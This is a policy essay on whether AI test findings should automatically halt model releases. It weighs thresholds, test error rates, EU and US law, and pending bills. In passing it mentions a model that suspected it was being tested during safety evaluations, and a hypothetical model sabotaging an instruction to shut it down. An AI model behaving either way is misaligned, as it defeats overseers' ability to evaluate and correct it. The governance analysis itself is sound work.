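A finding has automatic effect when it stops something without anyone having to decide. For most of the trading day, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes, regardless of what regulators think. No American or European law gives a finding about an AI model automatic effect.

The argument for changing that has four premises:

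1. Whether to hold back a model depends on a technical fact, such as whether it can break into a defended network without human help.
2. A testing body can establish that fact reliably.
3. Waiting for someone to decide is dangerous, because a model can do damage within days and nobody can recall published weights.
4. If the finding doesn't settle the matter, politicians will, and they may favour their friends.

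If all four were true, a bad test result should stop a release at once. Each is only partly true.

### Who sets the threshold

Much of the decision to stop a model isn't technical, because no experiment can determine how much harm should justify it. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 set different thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government stop a model that threatens a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let it act after an AI system had unintentionally caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

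The FRONTIER Act also asks outside evaluators whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Evaluators would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, which engineers have no special competence to do.

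A legislature can answer this objection by making the value judgement itself, in advance. In drink-driving laws, for example, legislators decide how much alcohol in the blood is too much, and a breathalyser only measures it. But they had years of crash data linking blood alcohol to deaths. No comparable data links Kestrel's four successes in ten attempts to the chance that it will kill 50 people. A law could still set a limit on the test score, but legislators would be guessing how much risk a given score represents.

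### How good the tests are

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The evidence supports this. In September 2025 the company reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A good result means little if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Results also depend on a test's settings, such as AISI's cap on tokens.

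Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The institute wants compulsory audits.

Experts can also disagree about what an undisputed result means. The government's side treated Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 as a step towards a cyberweapon, but a security researcher quoted by R Street, who had reviewed the same findings, thought Amazon was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

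The best reply is that immature tests are more likely to miss a danger than to report a false one. If Kestrel breaks into the simulated network, it has the skills that the network required. If it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. A success is therefore more reliable evidence about Kestrel's abilities than a failure. But a success is weaker evidence of danger than of ability, because real networks have defenders and Kestrel's safeguards may stop customers from using the ability.

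### What a mistaken hold costs

Speed matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because a decision made even a day after release can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A company can later switch off a model that stays on its own servers, so the case for letting a technical finding stop it automatically is weaker.

A mistaken hold also does harm. The developer loses sales, and network defenders lose a tool that could have found their vulnerabilities. R Street argues that the June shutdown also showed other countries that Washington could cut off American models at any time without giving a reason, which encourages them to build their own or buy elsewhere.

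Mistaken holds could be common even with a good test. Suppose developers want to release 40 models, of which 2 are over a danger threshold, and a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 3.8 of the 38 safe ones. About two in three of the resulting 5.6 holds are mistaken, because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones.

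Holding a model can be worthwhile even when the hold is probably a mistake. At 90% accuracy, there are 3.8 mistaken holds for every 1.8 correct ones, so holding flagged models is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous one does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a mistaken hold (3.8 ÷ 1.8). The table shows how this threshold changes with accuracy.

| Accuracy in both directions | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Share of holds that are mistaken | How costly a miss must be, compared with a mistaken hold |
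|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 83% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 68% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% | The same |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.38 | 16% | 0.2 times |

Suppose a long hold costs a developer $200 million, and a dangerous model, once released, has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected cost of releasing the model is $100 million, half the cost of a mistaken hold, so a test that is right 90% of the time doesn't justify a hold. If the damage would be $100 billion, the expected cost is $10 billion, and even the 80% test easily justifies one. Whether a hold is justified depends mostly on how bad the worst case is, which the test doesn't measure.

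#### A second review

A second test can greatly reduce the share of long holds that are mistaken, if it is quick and independent. Suppose every flagged model waits two weeks, at a cost of $20 million, while another team tests it with the same 90% accuracy. Only models that fail both tests face the long hold. On average, 1.62 dangerous models and 0.38 safe ones fail both, so about one long hold in five is mistaken, compared with two in three with one test.

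With $1 billion at stake, long holds after a single test would cost the developers of safe models $760 million and prevent $180 million in expected damage. Adding a second test would cut their cost to $152 million, half from short waits and half from mistaken long holds, while the holds would prevent $162 million in expected damage. The benefits would then slightly exceed the costs, but 0.38 dangerous models would get through on average, up from 0.2 with a single test.

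The improvement disappears if the second team repeats the first team's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, 1.9 safe models and 1.7 dangerous ones face the long hold. More than half of the long holds are mistaken, and the scheme does far more harm than good. This is awkward for the international network of testing institutes, whose members work towards shared methods, because a second team's findings are more useful when it tests differently from the first.

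None of this helps a legislature that doesn't know how many models are dangerous, and nobody has a trustworthy figure. If 10 in 40 were dangerous, the 90% test would flag 9 dangerous models and 3 safe ones, so only a quarter of the holds would be mistaken.

### Politicians and experts

There is good reason to fear political discretion. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but nothing in the secret framework is known to prevent them.

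Giving the decision to experts creates other problems. Voters can't remove them, and the EU's courts said in the Pfizer case that scientific legitimacy alone does not justify public power. Developers may also capture the experts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, expects that auditors who need no licence would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Large companies might also welcome strict tests that smaller rivals can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

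One way to limit capture, suggested in Anthropic's framework, is for the government to rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, though someone in government would still have to do the rating.

If a test result could stop a model automatically, political pressure would shift to the tester, because a president who couldn't overrule the result would take more interest in who ran the test. CAISI's director can lose the job within days. The head of the testing body would need a fixed term and legal protection against dismissal before its result could replace a minister's decision.

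### What EU law allows

EU law limits how much power an institution can delegate to other bodies. The rule comes from the 1958 judgment in *Meroni v High Authority* (9/56). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, which judges can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make policy. The bodies also had to meet the same standards as the High Authority, such as giving reasons.

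The court was more permissive in 2014, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12). An EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back more cheaply. Britain argued that the law gave the agency too much discretion.

Britain lost the case because ESMA's power was limited. ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, and a ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. Courts could review its decisions. The judges also noted that ESMA is an EU body created by the legislature, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

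"Financial stability" is an imprecise term, so the ruling suggests that the court will tolerate a good deal of expert judgement if the law sets conditions on it. The court would probably uphold an EU law that specified a test, a score and a maximum hold of two weeks, and provided access to a court. It would probably strike down a law that let the Scientific Panel stop any model it considered too risky for as long as it liked. Giving the same power to a private evaluator such as Apollo would be even riskier legally, because its position would be much closer to that of the bodies in *Meroni*.

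### Speech and due process in the United States

Congress would have to pass a law before a technical finding could stop a model in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it takes on a major question. They favour restricting dangerous models and think a licensing system could survive in court if Congress designed it carefully.

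Free speech is the harder question. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that block publication in advance. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein argued that he should not need an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights.

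The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and treats AI tools as speech. It worries that one official can block a whole model. It also expects audits backed by heavy fines to make developers withhold lawful answers to be safe, and it would limit such rules to a short list of catastrophic harms. A hold based on a model's hacking ability would address Cato's concerns much better than one based on the opinions in its answers.

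Even if releasing a model counts as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with the right procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to ban the film, and prove its case there. Under these rules, an automatic hold on a model would have to be short, and the government, rather than the developer, would have to start the lawsuit.

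Due process, the right to a fair procedure before losing property or liberty, is a smaller obstacle. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the city needed no hearing before seizing poultry it believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The case for acting first is stronger with a dangerous model, but the danger is harder to recognise than it is with rotten food.

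Being outside government doesn't necessarily disqualify the evaluator either. After *Consumers' Research*, a private body's figure can take effect if an agency has the power to reject it.

### What the American proposals would do

None of the main proposals gives a finding automatic effect. They differ in who stands between the finding and the order to stop.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what proof | For how long | With what appeal |
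|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | The government | Unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe | As the court orders | The government must go to court first |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | A hearing at the department, then a court |
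| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened outside testing | No limit stated | A petition within 48 hours, and a court |
| No new power | The developer | None required | Does not apply | Does not apply |

#### Amodei and Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system for blocking dangerous models two days before the government shut down his company's models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. His proposal would require outside testing of the most capable models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

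One option in Anthropic's accompanying framework would come closest to making a finding decisive. An agency could act only if there were one of four listed violations, such as a risk assessment or independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials would therefore need such a finding to stop a model for its risks, though they could still choose not to act on it. A developer could not block the agency by denying evaluators enough time or access, because that is another of the violations.

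#### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

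Critics thought the bill made it too hard to stop a model. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, objected that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill might make stopping a model harder than it is under existing law. Bullock was more sympathetic to the caution, because a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency power.

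Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The blogger thezvi quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and debate it later. The error-rate example supports thezvi's position when the possible damage is enormous and the hold is short, but it supports Cimino's once the hold lasts for months.

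#### The FRONTIER Act

If an evaluator working for Kestrel's developer decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act requires the evaluator to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This duty covers evaluators of developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security before deciding, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

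The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before the secretary issues a provisional order, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order needs a written finding, which must apply any testing methods the department has published. Violating either kind of order can cost $10 million a day.

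The evaluator's finding carries limited weight here, because the secretary can ignore the referral without giving reasons or stop a model that no evaluator has complained about. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Kestrel could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. Fable 5 was offline for less than half that time. If courts treat a model's release as speech, this part of the bill would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, and Anthropic's draft, though weak, would fit that ruling better.

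A small change would give the evaluator's finding more force. A referral could stop the release for two weeks while a different team repeated the test, unless the secretary lifted the hold sooner. After that, the release would go ahead unless the secretary signed an order blocking it and defended the order in court. If the secretary did nothing, a dangerous model would not be released immediately, nor would a safe one be blocked indefinitely. The hold would still need a narrow trigger, such as a specified test result, because "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves too much to the evaluator's judgment.

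#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a test result could not stop a model. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to turn it off. The order would stay in force while a company's petition was pending, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would be considered refused.

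The restriction protects honest testing, since developers would be reluctant to provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory if they could lose the product as a result. But because of it, the bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. That attack began inside an OpenAI test, with a model the company had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

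### The case against any such power

Some critics would give the government no power to stop models, even when a technical finding supports doing so. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that government checkpoints tend to grow. China began with a register of algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for chatbots a year later. Its regulators then withheld registration until they were satisfied with a model's politics. An American agency might first check whether a model helps hackers, then later question why it disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep CAISI's voluntary tests and rely on developers to cooperate.

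The warning about growth is reasonable, although China's government already controlled speech before it began registering chatbots. Events have weakened the case for relying on voluntary tests. Loesel published that proposal on 7 May, and five weeks later the US government used export controls to stop two models. It could do this without a shutdown power written into law, and because there was no such law, there was no published standard, deadline or hearing. R Street, which also opposes such controls, fears that any administration can now use them against a company it dislikes.

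Those who want no shutdown power would therefore also need a law to take away the existing tools. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave export controls alone, but according to Politico's account, as reported by CNA, the draft would bar every other department from suspending a model.

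Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to keep the authority to act whenever private evaluators fail. This is a reason not to require a technical finding for every order, as the strictest version of Anthropic's framework does, because an evaluator can miss a danger that an intelligence agency has seen. In such cases, the agency should have to present evidence that satisfies a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary.

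Neither House bill has become law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, still hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. On 19 November his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline, but not the text, of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules. The Kill Switch Act was also in committee, although its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before January, when Democrats take control of Congress. AP notes that Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Unless Congress overrode his veto, either bill would also need his signature, and signing would give up some of the freedom his administration used in June.
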